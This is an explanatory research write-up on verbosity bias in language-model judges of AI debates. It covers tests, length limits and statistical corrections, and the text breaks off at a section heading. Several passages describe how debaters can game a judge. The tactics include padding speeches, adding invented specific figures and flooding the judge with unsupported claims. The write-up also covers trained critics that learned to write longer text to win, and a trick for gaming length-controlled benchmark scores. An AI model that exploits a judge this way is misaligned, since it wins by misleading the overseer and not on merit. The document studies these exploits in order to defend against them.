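Even with a fixed number of rounds, one debater can write more than the other. If the judge rewards length itself, that debater can win without having the better case. Counting how often the more verbose debater wins is an easy check, but it can't distinguish a biased judge from one responding to better arguments.

### Why preferring longer answers does not prove bias

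A preference for longer text counts as verbosity bias only if it goes beyond what the content merits. Longer answers often contain more evidence, and a judge who prefers them for that reason is judging properly.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had Vicuna-7B, a small language model, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. They then had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to the same prompt in both orders, and recorded a draw when the two verdicts disagreed. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. Saito and colleagues conceded that this did not establish a bias, because the longer answers may really have been better.

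The pattern also varied between prompts. GPT-4's preference rose smoothly with length for the blog post and an email to a professor. For a smartphone comparison, its verdicts varied widely when the two answers were close in length. A judge's behaviour on one kind of text is therefore only a rough guide to its behaviour on another.

Verbosity bias is easier to test in debates about questions with known answers than in travel writing, because the debate judge's task is to pick the correct answer. Repeating a point adds no evidence, so it should not change the verdict. In an ordinary chatbot answer, repetition wastes the reader's time, so a good judge might reasonably mark the padded version down.

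### Adding and removing text

An expansion test is one way to separate length from content. The tester lengthens an answer without adding anything new, then asks the judge to choose between the two versions. In a truncation test, the tester cuts off part of a complete answer, so the longer version is better. The two tests work best together, because a judge who always picks the longer text will pass the truncation test.

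| How the judge decides | Padded copy or original? | Complete answer or truncated one? |
|---|---|---|
| Favours length | Padded copy | Complete |
| Weighs content | Original, or no preference | Complete |
| Favours brevity | Original | Truncated |
| Guesses | No preference | No preference |

Saito and colleagues describe an early expansion test in which Zheng and colleagues (2023) lengthened lists by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the repetitive list more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. Repeated items are easy to spot, though, and more natural padding may sway judges more.

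In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used both tests on five models. The expansion test had 50 pairs, with originals averaging 64 words and expanded versions averaging 178. The truncation test had 25 answers averaging 485 words, which Soumik cut to about 40% of their length. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer text minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no overall preference.

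| Judge | Padding score | Padding score when reasoning step by step | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, three judges favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter text. With the same prompt, all five nearly always correctly judged truncated answers to be worse, and they still did so at least 92% of the time when they reasoned step by step.

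The evidence that Claude prefers brevity is weak. A score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance unless nearly all the other verdicts were ties. The score also doesn't show how often a judge called a tie. A score of +0.40 could mean 35 verdicts for the longer text and 15 for the shorter, or 20 for the longer and 30 ties.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the padding score for four of the five judges and moved GPT-4o from neutral to clearly favouring length. On a separate set of chatbot answers, the same instruction raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58% to 65%. A prompt can therefore make a judge more accurate overall but also more biased towards length, so a project should test its judge with the exact prompt it plans to use.

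A model wrote the expanded versions in Soumik's pairs, and in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expansion" was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, which kept the direction of the preference right, but those 16 pairs did not test padding. Anyone who has a model write padded copies should count the words and have a person check that the new text adds no claims.

The test also needs to control for formatting. Four of the five judges strongly preferred a version with headings, lists and bold text to plain prose with the same content, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76 on the same scale. If a padded speech also gains bullet points, the test can't show whether the judge preferred the added length or the formatting.

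### Accuracy when the correct side is longer

A project that already has judged debates with known answers can look for the bias without writing any new text:

length gap = accuracy when the correct side is longer − accuracy when the correct side is shorter.

A judge that ignores length should have a gap near zero, provided the two groups of debates are equally difficult. Suppose a judge has read 200 debates, with these invented results:

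| | Debates | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side longer | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Correct side shorter | 100 | 72 | 72% |

The length gap is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 29. The judge's overall accuracy, 81%, does not show this gap.

Saito and colleagues proposed this measure and applied it to conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful of two assistants. GPT-4's rate of agreement with people was 33 points higher when they had preferred the longer conversation. The gap for GPT-3.5 was 43 points. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to answers to questions about images and found a gap of 33 points for GPT-4o.

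These gaps may overstate the bias, because human labels contain mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 70 of 100 pairs, and people pick the wrong answer 20% of the time regardless of length. They will label the longer answer as better in 62 pairs, and 56 of those labels will be right. They will label the shorter answer as better in the other 38, and 24 of those labels will be right. A perfect judge would agree with the human labels in 90% of the first group and 63% of the second, a gap of 27 points with no bias. Debates with reliably known answers avoid this problem.

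Comparing a judge's accuracy when the correct side is longer with its accuracy when that side is shorter does not control for difficulty. A debater with a strong case may write more because there is more to quote, so debates with a longer correct side would be easier to judge. The honest debater may also write less on hard questions because there is little evidence to find. In both cases, a judge that ignores length would still be more accurate when the correct side is longer.

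The measure also puts every debate into one of two groups, so it treats a debate where one side wrote 5% more the same as one where that side wrote three times as much. Saito and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the length difference. A judge that favors the longer side only when the difference is large may look only slightly biased on average, especially if the two sides wrote similar amounts in most of the sampled debates.

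### Swapping the padding

A more reliable version of the test controls which side is longer. The experimenter starts with debates in which both sides are about the same length and makes two copies of each. They lengthen the correct side in one copy and the wrong side in the other, by the same number of words. The question and the evidence stay the same, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

A model judge reads each copy in both answer orders, and the experimenter averages the probabilities it gives. Suppose the results for 100 debates are:

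| | Right when the wrong side is longer | Wrong when the wrong side is longer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when the correct side is longer** | 68 | 20 |
| **Wrong when the correct side is longer** | 4 | 8 |

The judge's accuracy is 88% when the correct side is longer and 72% when it is shorter. The judge chose the longer side in both copies of 20 debates and the shorter side in both copies of four. If padding had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 650 tests.

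A third copy with both sides padded shows whether the judge can still use a transcript of that length. Repeating the test with one side 1.5, two and three times as long as the other shows how much extra text it takes to change the judge's verdict.

Human judges can read several debates but only one version of each, so the test loses the advantage of pairing. Detecting a gap between 88% and 72% would take about 95 verdicts on each version, or roughly $1,500 in total at $8 a verdict.

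### Padding with detail

The content of padding can matter as much as its length. In the pilot debate from earlier sections, the side arguing for a fuel shortage could repeat that the pilot keeps checking the gauge. It could also add that the gauge is to the left of the altimeter and that the ship burns hydrogen. None of this adds evidence of a shortage, but the specific details may make the speech seem better informed.

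Zou and colleagues found that judges are very susceptible to text that goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. The researchers call an answer more informative if it does this to a greater extent. GPT-4o agreed with the human preference 85% of the time when people had chosen the more informative answer and 26% when they had chosen the less informative one. This 59-point gap is almost twice GPT-4o's length gap, and it was still 45 points when the researchers kept only pairs of similar length.

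In one example, the question was what a park in a photograph was called. One answer correctly explained that the image did not show the name, while the other made up a name and said it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the made-up name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

GPT-4o also judged which answer was more informative, which may have inflated its own gap. The human labels may also contain errors of the kind described above. Even so, a bias toward detail could explain why GPT-4o looked neutral in Soumik's expansion test but had a large length gap here. Soumik's expansions were meant to add no facts, while naturally longer answers often add claims that may be false.

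A debate project should therefore run the swap twice, once with repetition and once with specific but irrelevant detail. If only the detail changes verdicts, removing repetition from speeches won't help much. In debates with checked quotes, the judge can at least see which details come from the source.

### Model judges in debates

Khan and colleagues looked for verbosity bias in debates with a tournament. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 each debated with target lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words per argument, making six players. They argued over 291 QuALITY questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. The researchers then gave each player an Elo rating, a skill score that they calculated from its wins and losses. The expected share of wins for a player rated *d* points above its opponent is

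1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of debates, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91%.

Ratings rose with argument length, and Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge preferred longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. The tournament doesn't establish this, because the content changed along with the length. A player with 300 words can fit about three times as many quotes as one with 100, so some of its extra wins may have been deserved. Padding the 100-word arguments to 300 words without adding evidence would show how much of the increase came from length alone.

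Khan and colleagues tested critique-and-refinement, in which another model criticises a debater's draft and the debater revises it. Revised arguments won more often than unrevised ones, but many were much longer, so the researchers could not tell whether revision had improved the arguments or only lengthened them. Even after they introduced word limits, revised arguments tended to be longer within the permitted range. Anyone testing a similar method needs to compare revised and unrevised arguments of the same length.

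Their separate experiment with human judges compared debates with speeches of about 100 words to debates with speeches of about 300 words. It does not test for this bias, because both sides in each debate wrote long speeches or both wrote short ones.

Liu and colleagues used more recent models in the screening before their study of human judges. Six models judged each detective debate in its original form and again after the researchers had added a rhetorical device to one side. In 16 of the altered debates, the device was extra length. For each model, eight of those lengthened the side it had originally rejected, so it had eight chances to switch to the longer side.

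| Judge | Switched to the longer side |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 |

These counts exaggerate the bias. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if at least one of the six models moved towards the altered side and none moved away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. Each model also gave only one verdict per debate, so some switches may be random. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is still striking, because it did switch in four of the 48 debates with other devices. The range from zero to seven suggests that general ability is a poor guide to whether a model favours length, and that each judge needs its own test.

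### People and longer arguments

Models may have learned from people to favour length. In the data that Saito and colleagues used, human raters also tended to choose the longer of two conversations. This evidence has the same weakness as GPT-4's preference for longer blog posts, because the longer conversations may have been more helpful.

Liu and colleagues tested people more directly in their main experiment. In 64 of the 68 debates, they added one of four devices to one side: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, in which a debater keeps returning to one early point as the standard for judging everything else.

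The pooled effect is 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = .002). According to the researchers' statistical model, people chose the first speaker in 69% of debates when that speaker used a device and in 52% when the opponent did. Moving a device from one side to the other therefore changed the first speaker's vote share by about 17 points, and the pooled effect is half that difference.

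Of the four devices, extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the differences between devices were not detectable. The interval for extra length runs from −0.8 to 22.3, which includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant on its own. Only 72 people judged the debates with extra length, and the experiment would have needed about 155 to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point shift.

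Even a significant result would not have established verbosity bias, because the longer side had more evidence as well as more words. Liu and colleagues gave that side an additional reason to suspect the accused, with supporting facts and an explanation. The plan for its argument and rebuttal grew from eight sentences to twelve. A careful judge unaffected by length could reasonably find the longer case more convincing.

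For example, in a story about a stolen necklace, the second speaker had the extra text and accused an innocent colonel. One participant found this speaker more persuasive for pointing out that the colonel's baggy suit had large pockets. The researchers' notes for the story list the pockets as an additional reason to suspect him, so the participant may have responded to the added evidence instead of the length.

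The human results are also harder to generalise because model judges had screened the debates. The 8.6 points were measured only on altered debates that had already swayed at least one model. Unscreened longer speeches might have a smaller effect.

The effect of a device also seemed to depend on speaking order. People chose the side with the device 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. In the unaltered debates, they chose the first speaker 71% of the time. Adding a device did not measurably help the first speaker, but it raised the second speaker's share from 29% to 50%. These comparisons are rough because only 72 people judged the unaltered debates. An experimenter who lengthened only the first speaker's case might have concluded that the devices had no effect.

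Warning judges about length may help, but the evidence is weak. When asked after their verdicts, 21% of the people who had read a debate with extra length identified both the longer side and the device it had used, compared with about 8% for each of the other three devices. Across all four devices, people who correctly identified the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. People who identified the altered side were also no more accurate about the culprit.

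### When the bias lowers accuracy

Verbosity bias affects a verdict only when one side is longer. Its effect on average accuracy depends on how often the longer side is correct.

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when both sides are equally long. The log-odds of a correct verdict are then log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If verbosity bias adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever side is longer, accuracy rises to 87% when the correct side is longer and falls to 71% when the wrong side is longer.

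| How often the correct side is longer | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always | 87% |
| Half the time | 79% |
| Never | 71% |

When length is unrelated to correctness, a 16-point gap lowers average accuracy by only about one point, because the judge's extra correct verdicts when the correct side is longer nearly balance its extra wrong ones when that side is shorter. If the correct side is longer in more than about 57% of debates, the biased judge scores better than an unbiased one. A project that checks only average accuracy could easily approve this judge.

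The same judge could do much worse once debaters change how they write. Zou and colleagues showed a similar effect with informativeness. In their original set of image questions, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, and most of the judges they tested were over 65% accurate. When they rebalanced the set so that the more informative answer was worse in half the pairs, accuracy fell to around 55%, only slightly better than guessing.

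Verbosity bias distorts comparisons between debaters even when it barely changes average accuracy. If two debaters are equally skilled but one always writes more, this judge would give that one about 58% of the wins, a lead of roughly 56 Elo points, even if both argued for the correct answer equally often.

### What training rewards

A debater trained on a judge's verdicts learns whatever raises its chance of winning. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, for example, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using pairs of speeches for the same side of the same debate. Each speech's reward was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. Training moved the model towards the speech with the higher reward, and more strongly when the difference in reward was large.

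Suppose two speeches make the same argument, but one is padded. The judge ends up 60% confident after the padded speech and 55% confident after the concise one. The method multiplies the difference by a scaling factor and converts the result into a target preference. With an invented factor of 10, the target is

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × 0.05)) ≈ 0.62.

The model therefore learns to favour the padded speech by 62 to 38. A penalty for moving too far from the original model slows the change, but thousands of pairs like this would all move the model towards padding. The reward depends only on the judge's confidence, so the method would treat a five-point gain from padding the same as one from a better quote.

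Training of this kind can still reward good arguments. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, a model judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training. They had further trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts, which made its confidence more reliable. But a judge that learns from human verdicts may also learn any human preference for length.

The clearest evidence that trained debaters write longer arguments comes from the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues. In early runs without word limits, the critic learned to write much longer critiques without being told to. Once it was winning almost every time, the reward contained very little information about the solutions, because a correct solution was nearly as likely to lose as a wrong one. Liu and colleagues had instructed their debaters to use extra length, so their study could not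 show whether models would discover the tactic themselves.

Only the critic's text grew in this way. If two debaters with the same role train together, both may write more. Their length advantages would then cancel out, and the judge would have more to read without either case being better.

Dishonest debaters may benefit more from padding than honest ones. A debater with a decisive quote can win in two sentences, while one defending a wrong answer has no such quote and may need to hide that with extra text. If so, training would make arguments for wrong answers longer on average, which is the least favourable case in the table above. None of the experiments described here measured this, but a project can check it by comparing the lengths of arguments for correct and wrong answers during training.

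Selecting among versions of a speech can have the same effect without any training. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, for example, a model picks the most persuasive version of each speech. If such a model favours length, it will pick longer versions more often than it should.

During training, a project should track the average length of each side's speeches and how often the longer side wins. Longer speeches don't by themselves prove that a debater is exploiting the judge, because they may contain more evidence. Counting the different verified quotes per 100 words helps to distinguish added evidence from padding. If speeches double in length but contain the same quotes, the extra words are probably padding.

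The project also needs to repeat the padding swap as speeches grow, because a judge that passes when one side writes 1.5 times as much as the other may fail when the ratio reaches four. If the gap is large, the project can limit the length of speeches before the judge reads them, or correct debaters' ratings for length statistically afterwards. Correcting the ratings would not change the rewards that debaters have already learned from, so a project that trains on verdicts needs to control length from the start.

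## Limiting the length of arguments before the judge reads them

Giving both debaters the same amount of space is the most direct way to stop either from winning by writing more. A limit also works during training, because a debater can't earn a reward for words the judge never sees. However, language models don't reliably keep to word limits, and careless enforcement can remove the evidence a verdict depends on.

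### Enforcing a word limit on a model

Khan and colleagues asked their debaters to limit each speech to 100 words. They repeated the limit in the prompt just before the model wrote its argument, and explained that 100 words is about one short paragraph and one quote. They also told debaters not to waste words on a closing "In summary" paragraph.

Asking was not enough. GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to the requested length, but Claude 2.1 sometimes exceeded it by 70 words. The researchers therefore used rejection sampling, which means generating more drafts than necessary and discarding those that break a rule. Their software worked in five steps:

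1. It generated three drafts for each one needed. The debaters in the main experiment chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech, so the software generated 48.
2. It rejected any draft whose argument had fewer than 70 words or more than 150. The model's private notes did not count.
3. If fewer than 16 valid drafts remained, it made up the number with rejected ones and truncated any that were too long.
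4. If the cut fell inside a quotation, it closed the quotation so that the quote checker could still verify the remaining words.
5. It added a marker to the end of each truncated argument, which shows the judge that text is missing.

Asking debaters for 100 words but allowing 150 reduces the number of rejected speeches. The models' speeches usually varied around the requested length, so a debater asked for 150 words would exceed the limit about half the time.

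With 48 drafts, the software should rarely need to truncate anything, because about 29 remain if 60% are valid. The risk is greater for a project that needs one draft per speech and generates only three. At the same 60% rate, all three would fail 6.4% of the time (0.4³), and about a third of six-speech debates would contain at least one rejected draft. Generating six drafts per speech would cut that to about 2%.

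The lower limit is less strict than the upper one. When no valid drafts remain, the software shortens long drafts but cannot lengthen short ones, so a 50-word speech could still reach the judge.

### Matching debate with consultancy

Khan and colleagues gave each consultant twice as much space as a debater, with a target of 200 words per speech and a permitted range of 140 to 300. Over three rounds, two debaters can write up to 900 words in total (2 × 3 × 150), and so can one consultant (3 × 300).

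Debate and consultancy first had equal length limits in an experiment with 16 questions and 318 human judgements. Debate's earlier advantage might have come only from its longer transcripts, but debate still did better with equal limits, which makes that explanation unlikely.

In this comparison, the judge reads about the same amount of expert text in a debate as in a consultancy, but the answers don't get equal space. The consultant has 900 words for one answer, while each debater has 450. Limiting the consultant to 150 words per speech would give each answer the same space, but the debate would then be twice as long as the consultancy, and nobody could tell whether the second debater or the extra text had helped. The limits also cover only the experts' words, and a consultancy transcript includes the judge's questions.

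Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's allowance, but they let judges decide when to stop, so only the limits per round matched. Human debates took a third fewer rounds than human consultancies, but debaters used more of their allowance in each round, so the experts' text was only about 11% shorter in total.

### Limits on characters, quotations and hidden reasoning

Michael and colleagues limited each debate speech to 750 characters, or roughly 125 words, and up to 250 of those characters could be quotation. In pilot debates, shorter limits sometimes made it hard to make a complete argument, and debaters did not always fill longer ones. The researchers warned that other kinds of questions may need different limits.

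The table gives the average amount the experts wrote per round. The quotation column counts only material that had not already appeared in the session.

| Setting | Characters, out of 1,500 | Quoted characters, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 1,319 (88%) | 362 (72%) |
| Human consultancy | 1,004 (67%) | 402 (80%) |
| AI debate | 1,188 (79%) | 127 (25%) |
| AI consultancy | 926 (62%) | 169 (34%) |

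The GPT-4 debaters wrote almost as much as the human debaters but quoted about a third as much new evidence. A limit on text is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence the judge will get. The separate limit on quotations let debaters reveal at most about 1.8% of the story per round, so that the judge had to rely on their arguments.

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) limits the length of turns in a different kind of debate, which ranks language models by ability. Two models answer a question, criticise each other's answers and ask each other follow-up questions, and a committee of other models picks the better of the two. Most turns can be up to 300 words long, or 400 for tasks such as writing and coding. A turn that combines an answer, a criticism and a new question can be twice as long. The software cuts off anything beyond the limit.

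These limits include the model's private reasoning. Under a 300-word limit, a model that uses 200 words for planning has 100 left for its answer, and one that plans for too long may have its answer cut off. Counting private reasoning makes sense if the aim is to give both models equal time to think. It is unnecessary for controlling verbosity bias, because hidden text can't sway the judge.

### Telling the judge to ignore length

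Zhao and colleagues also instructed their judges not to let length influence the verdict, and to choose the shorter answer when the two were equally good. These instructions conflict, because breaking ties by length lets length influence the verdict. The published ablations removed the debate and the committee's discussion, so they don't show whether the instructions worked.

*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) comes closer to a test. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were told to disregard the length of the conversation when comparing simulated job interviews. Total length then had a very small effect, in favour of shorter interviews. Average utterance length had a stronger effect, with the judges still preferring interviews with longer utterances.

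The study concluded that the instruction works against a preference for longer conversations. But its analysis covers only judgements made with the instruction, so it can't show how much difference the instruction made. Interviews with longer utterances may also have been better. The result for utterances is probably more relevant to debates, because when both sides make the same number of speeches, a debater can write more only by making each speech longer.

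Other changes to the prompt have not worked consistently either. Soumik compared several ways of reducing bias, including a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging in both orders, and none reduced verbosity bias in every judge. The main comparison did not include a plain instruction to ignore length.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or truncating answers to a fixed length. Telling the judge to penalise length could make it prefer a short, incomplete case. A project team can check for this by running the padding swap from the previous section with and without the instruction. The instruction is too weak if accuracy is still higher when the correct side is longer, and too strong if accuracy is now higher when the correct side is shorter. The instruction is easy to add, but there is too little evidence to rely on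 it without also limiting length.

### Choosing what to limit

Words are the natural unit for human judges, because reading time depends mainly on the number of words. They work badly for code and mathematics, where a formula such as "x=(a+b)/(c+d)" counts as one word because it has no spaces. Characters avoid this problem but slightly favour debaters who use short words. Tokens correspond most closely to what a model judge processes, but models tokenize text differently, so Zhao and colleagues measured every model's text with the same tokenizer, counting each word as 4/3 of a token. In ordinary prose, the choice of unit makes little difference as long as both sides have the same rule.

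A limit on the whole debate is more flexible than a limit on each speech, but debaters can exploit it. If the limit is 450 words over three rounds, a debater could write 50 words in each of the first two and 350 in the last, which the opponent can't answer. Researchers who want some flexibility could combine the two limits, for example by allowing 450 words in total and no more than 200 in any speech.

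An upper limit alone still lets one side write much more than the other. Under a 150-word limit, one debater could write 30 words and the opponent 150, which is five times as many. Adding a 70-word minimum reduces the largest possible ratio to 2.1. Khan and colleagues' experiment on argument length used narrower ranges, with largest possible ratios of about 1.4 for the short speeches and 1.2 for the long ones. Narrower ranges require generating more drafts because more of them fall outside the range. A minimum also forces a debater with a decisive 20-word reply to pad it, so dropping the minimum for rebuttals may be better if the judge has shown little bias towards length.

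The project must also decide whether quotations count toward the word limit. If they don't, a debater can fill the transcript with long extracts. If they do, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, every quoted word leaves one fewer for explaining why the quote matters. A separate allowance for quotations removes that trade-off. For instance, each speech could have 100 words of argument and up to 50 of quotation, with no transfer between the two. The quotation allowance should cover only verified quotes that are new to the debate, or debaters could fill it with made-up or repeated quotes.

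### How limits fail

Debaters may treat the maximum as a target and write speeches just below it. Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words and allowed 150, which gives an untrained model no reason to aim for 150. A model trained on the judge's verdicts may still learn to write longer speeches if those win more often, so tracking speech lengths during training is still necessary.

A debater can also fit many thinly supported claims into the same number of words. Suppose a 150-word speech makes ten claims of 15 words each, and refuting a claim takes 40 words. The opponent can answer three in the next speech and seven in the next two, which leaves three unanswered even if the debater makes no new claims. It is a warning sign if the number of claims per speech rises while the share supported by a quote falls. One remedy is to have each debater name the claim their case depends on most and to tell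 the judge that unanswered side points count for little. None of the experiments described here tested this.

Dense speeches may do well because model judges favour arguments with more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises research from 2024 which found that longer answers beat shorter ones with model judges mainly because they contain more information. If that holds for debates, debaters under a word limit will compete to say more per word instead of writing more. This helps when the information is true and relevant, but a judge who can't see the source may have trouble telling when it isn't.

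A tight limit may also remove the step that proves the point. If the honest debater needs 170 words to connect two quotes and the limit is lower, the software rejects every draft that makes the connection and keeps those that leave it out. Rejection sampling makes this hard to notice, because every speech the judge sees is complete and within the limit. On questions with known answers, the project can compare the drafts that were too long with the valid ones. If the decisive quote or inference appears more often in the long drafts, the limit is too low for that kind of question.

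Truncation does the most obvious damage. Soumik's judges nearly always preferred complete answers to truncated ones, so a debater whose speech loses its ending is at a serious disadvantage. Truncation can also reverse the meaning of a quotation. In the invented story about the pilot, suppose the honest debater quotes the line "The gauge read empty, as it had since the day it broke." If the software cuts the speech after "empty" and closes the quotation, the remaining words still match the story exactly, so the judge sees a verified quote that supports the wrong answer.

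Truncation harms one side more if that side exceeds the limit more often. Suppose 90% of one debater's drafts are valid but only 60% of the other's. With three drafts per speech, the first debater has no valid draft in about one of every 1,000 speeches, and the second in about one of every 16. The project should count truncated speeches separately for each debater and, where it knows the answer, for the correct and wrong sides. Generating more drafts or asking the model to shorten its own speech is better than cutting the text. If truncation is unavoidable, the software should remove whole sentences and never part of a quotation.

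Choosing drafts of similar length can also reduce the need for cutting. In *JudgeBench* (2024), both answers in each pair came from the same model. The correct answers averaged 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561, although lengths within individual pairs could still have differed widely. Using one model for both sides of a debate may not produce equal lengths, because the sides have different tasks. But with 16 valid drafts for each side, the software could select one persuasive draft from each so that the two differ by no more than ten words.

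### Whether the truth needs more words

The main objection to word limits is that the truth can be more complicated than a falsehood. Suppose the debate is about which of two hospitals treats patients more successfully. The dishonest debater writes, "Hospital A lost 3% of its patients and Hospital B lost 6%, so A is safer." This argument is 16 words long, and both figures are accurate.

The honest debater needs these invented figures:

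| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 deaths among 900 (2%) | 5 deaths among 500 (1%) |
| Severe cases | 12 deaths among 100 (12%) | 55 deaths among 500 (11%) |
| All patients | 30 deaths among 1,000 (3%) | 60 deaths among 1,000 (6%) |

Hospital B does better with both kinds of patient, and its overall death rate is higher only because it treats many more of the severe cases. Explaining this takes about 35 words, so a limit of 20 words per speech would favour the wrong answer in a single round, even though the limit is the same for both sides. The project team can't correct this by giving the honest debater more space, because in real use they don't know which debater is honest.

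Debaters can use later rounds to explain what didn't fit in the first. The honest debater could first write that B has lower death rates for both mild and severe cases, then explain in the second round why B's overall death rate is higher. This works only if the judge keeps reading and the dishonest debater doesn't use the second round to raise another simple but misleading point. Several short speeches can give a debater the same total space as one long speech, but they also let the opponent respond after each step.

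Verified quotations can save words too. If the table is in the source, the honest debater can quote the two rows that matter without having to persuade the judge that the figures are real. But some correct answers aren't stated in any one passage. Among the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, 26% involved a correct answer that was hard to show with quotes, and 14% involved one that required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. For consultancies, the shares were 5% and 4%. These results don't prove that more words would have helped, but a project should try a higher limit on these kinds of questions first.

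A debate also needs only enough space to settle the point that decides the answer, so it can be shorter than the full argument. Michael and colleagues even recommend training models on questions whose full argument is too long for a debate. They acknowledge that this may fail when knowledge comes from very many examples, as an expert's intuition does, because even an honest debater may be unable to justify it briefly.

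More space can also help the dishonest debater. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates about physics, run by Barnes and Christiano (2020), in which a dishonest debater could make a long argument with many parts. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in their own debates, which used short speeches and quotations from a story. Their debates differed from these in several other ways, so the short speeches may not be the reason.

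This objection is a reason to test the limit. On questions with known answers, the project can raise the limit for both sides and compare the verdicts under each limit. If accuracy rises mainly on questions that need several steps of reasoning, the old limit was probably too tight. If accuracy falls, the extra space may be helping the dishonest side more.

### What equal lengths leave in place

When both speeches are the same length, neither debater can benefit from a judge's preference for longer text. The judge's reading time is also predictable.

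Khan and colleagues' rule permits a range of lengths, so one speech can still be much longer than the other. If one debater makes a complete case in 80 words and the other pads a weaker one to 150, both speeches satisfy the rule, yet a biased judge may prefer the second. An experimenter can check whether this matters with the padding swap, making one side 75 words long and the other 145. If the judge's accuracy depends on which side has the padding, the range is too wide for that judge.

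Even equal lengths don't ensure that the judge weighs content properly. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes model judges' tendency to give more credit to answers with specific details, such as figures, technical terms and citations of authoritative sources. A debater can add these without adding length, by replacing "the tank was low" with "the tank was at 11.4%". In debates with verified quotes, the judge can be instructed to count a figure or citation as evidence only if it appears inside a verified quote. The project still has to test whether the judge follows that instruction, for example by adding an invented figure outside the quotation marks and checking whether the verdict changes.

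## Correcting verdicts and ratings for length afterwards

A word limit works only if it is set before the debaters write. Researchers who already have verdicts on speeches of unequal length, or who want to allow longer speeches for complicated arguments, can instead estimate how much their judge favours length and subtract that effect from the result. The best-known method comes from a benchmark that ranks chatbots.

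### How Length-Controlled AlpacaEval works

The benchmark, AlpacaEval, gives every chatbot the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model and states the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. Because the judge favoured longer answers, developers could raise the win rate by making a chatbot write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what each win rate would be if the chatbot and the baseline wrote equally long answers.

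They fitted a logistic regression with three terms, for the model, the length difference and the instruction:

log-odds that the chatbot wins = (θₘ − θ₀) + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ₀) × γₓ.

The subscript m stands for the chatbot and 0 for the baseline. θ is a model's general strength. Δ is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ measures how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty.

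The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length adds less and less as the length difference grows. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and a difference of two gives 0.96.

To correct the win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions:

corrected win rate = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−[(θₘ − θ₀) + (ψₘ − ψ₀) × γₓ])).

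Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so their corrected win rates against each other still add up to 100%, and a model compared with itself scores 50%.

The first stage of fitting estimates each instruction's difficulty using data from all the chatbots. The second estimates the remaining parameters separately for each chatbot, so adding a new chatbot doesn't change the existing scores.

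The second stage also mildly penalizes large values of φ, which makes the correction harder to game. Without the penalty, a developer could cut nearly every answer to a few characters and leave intact only those that beat the baseline at about the same length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. A debater could similarly write one-line speeches whenever its case is weak, which is a reason to keep a minimum length even when correcting afterwards.

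### What the correction achieved

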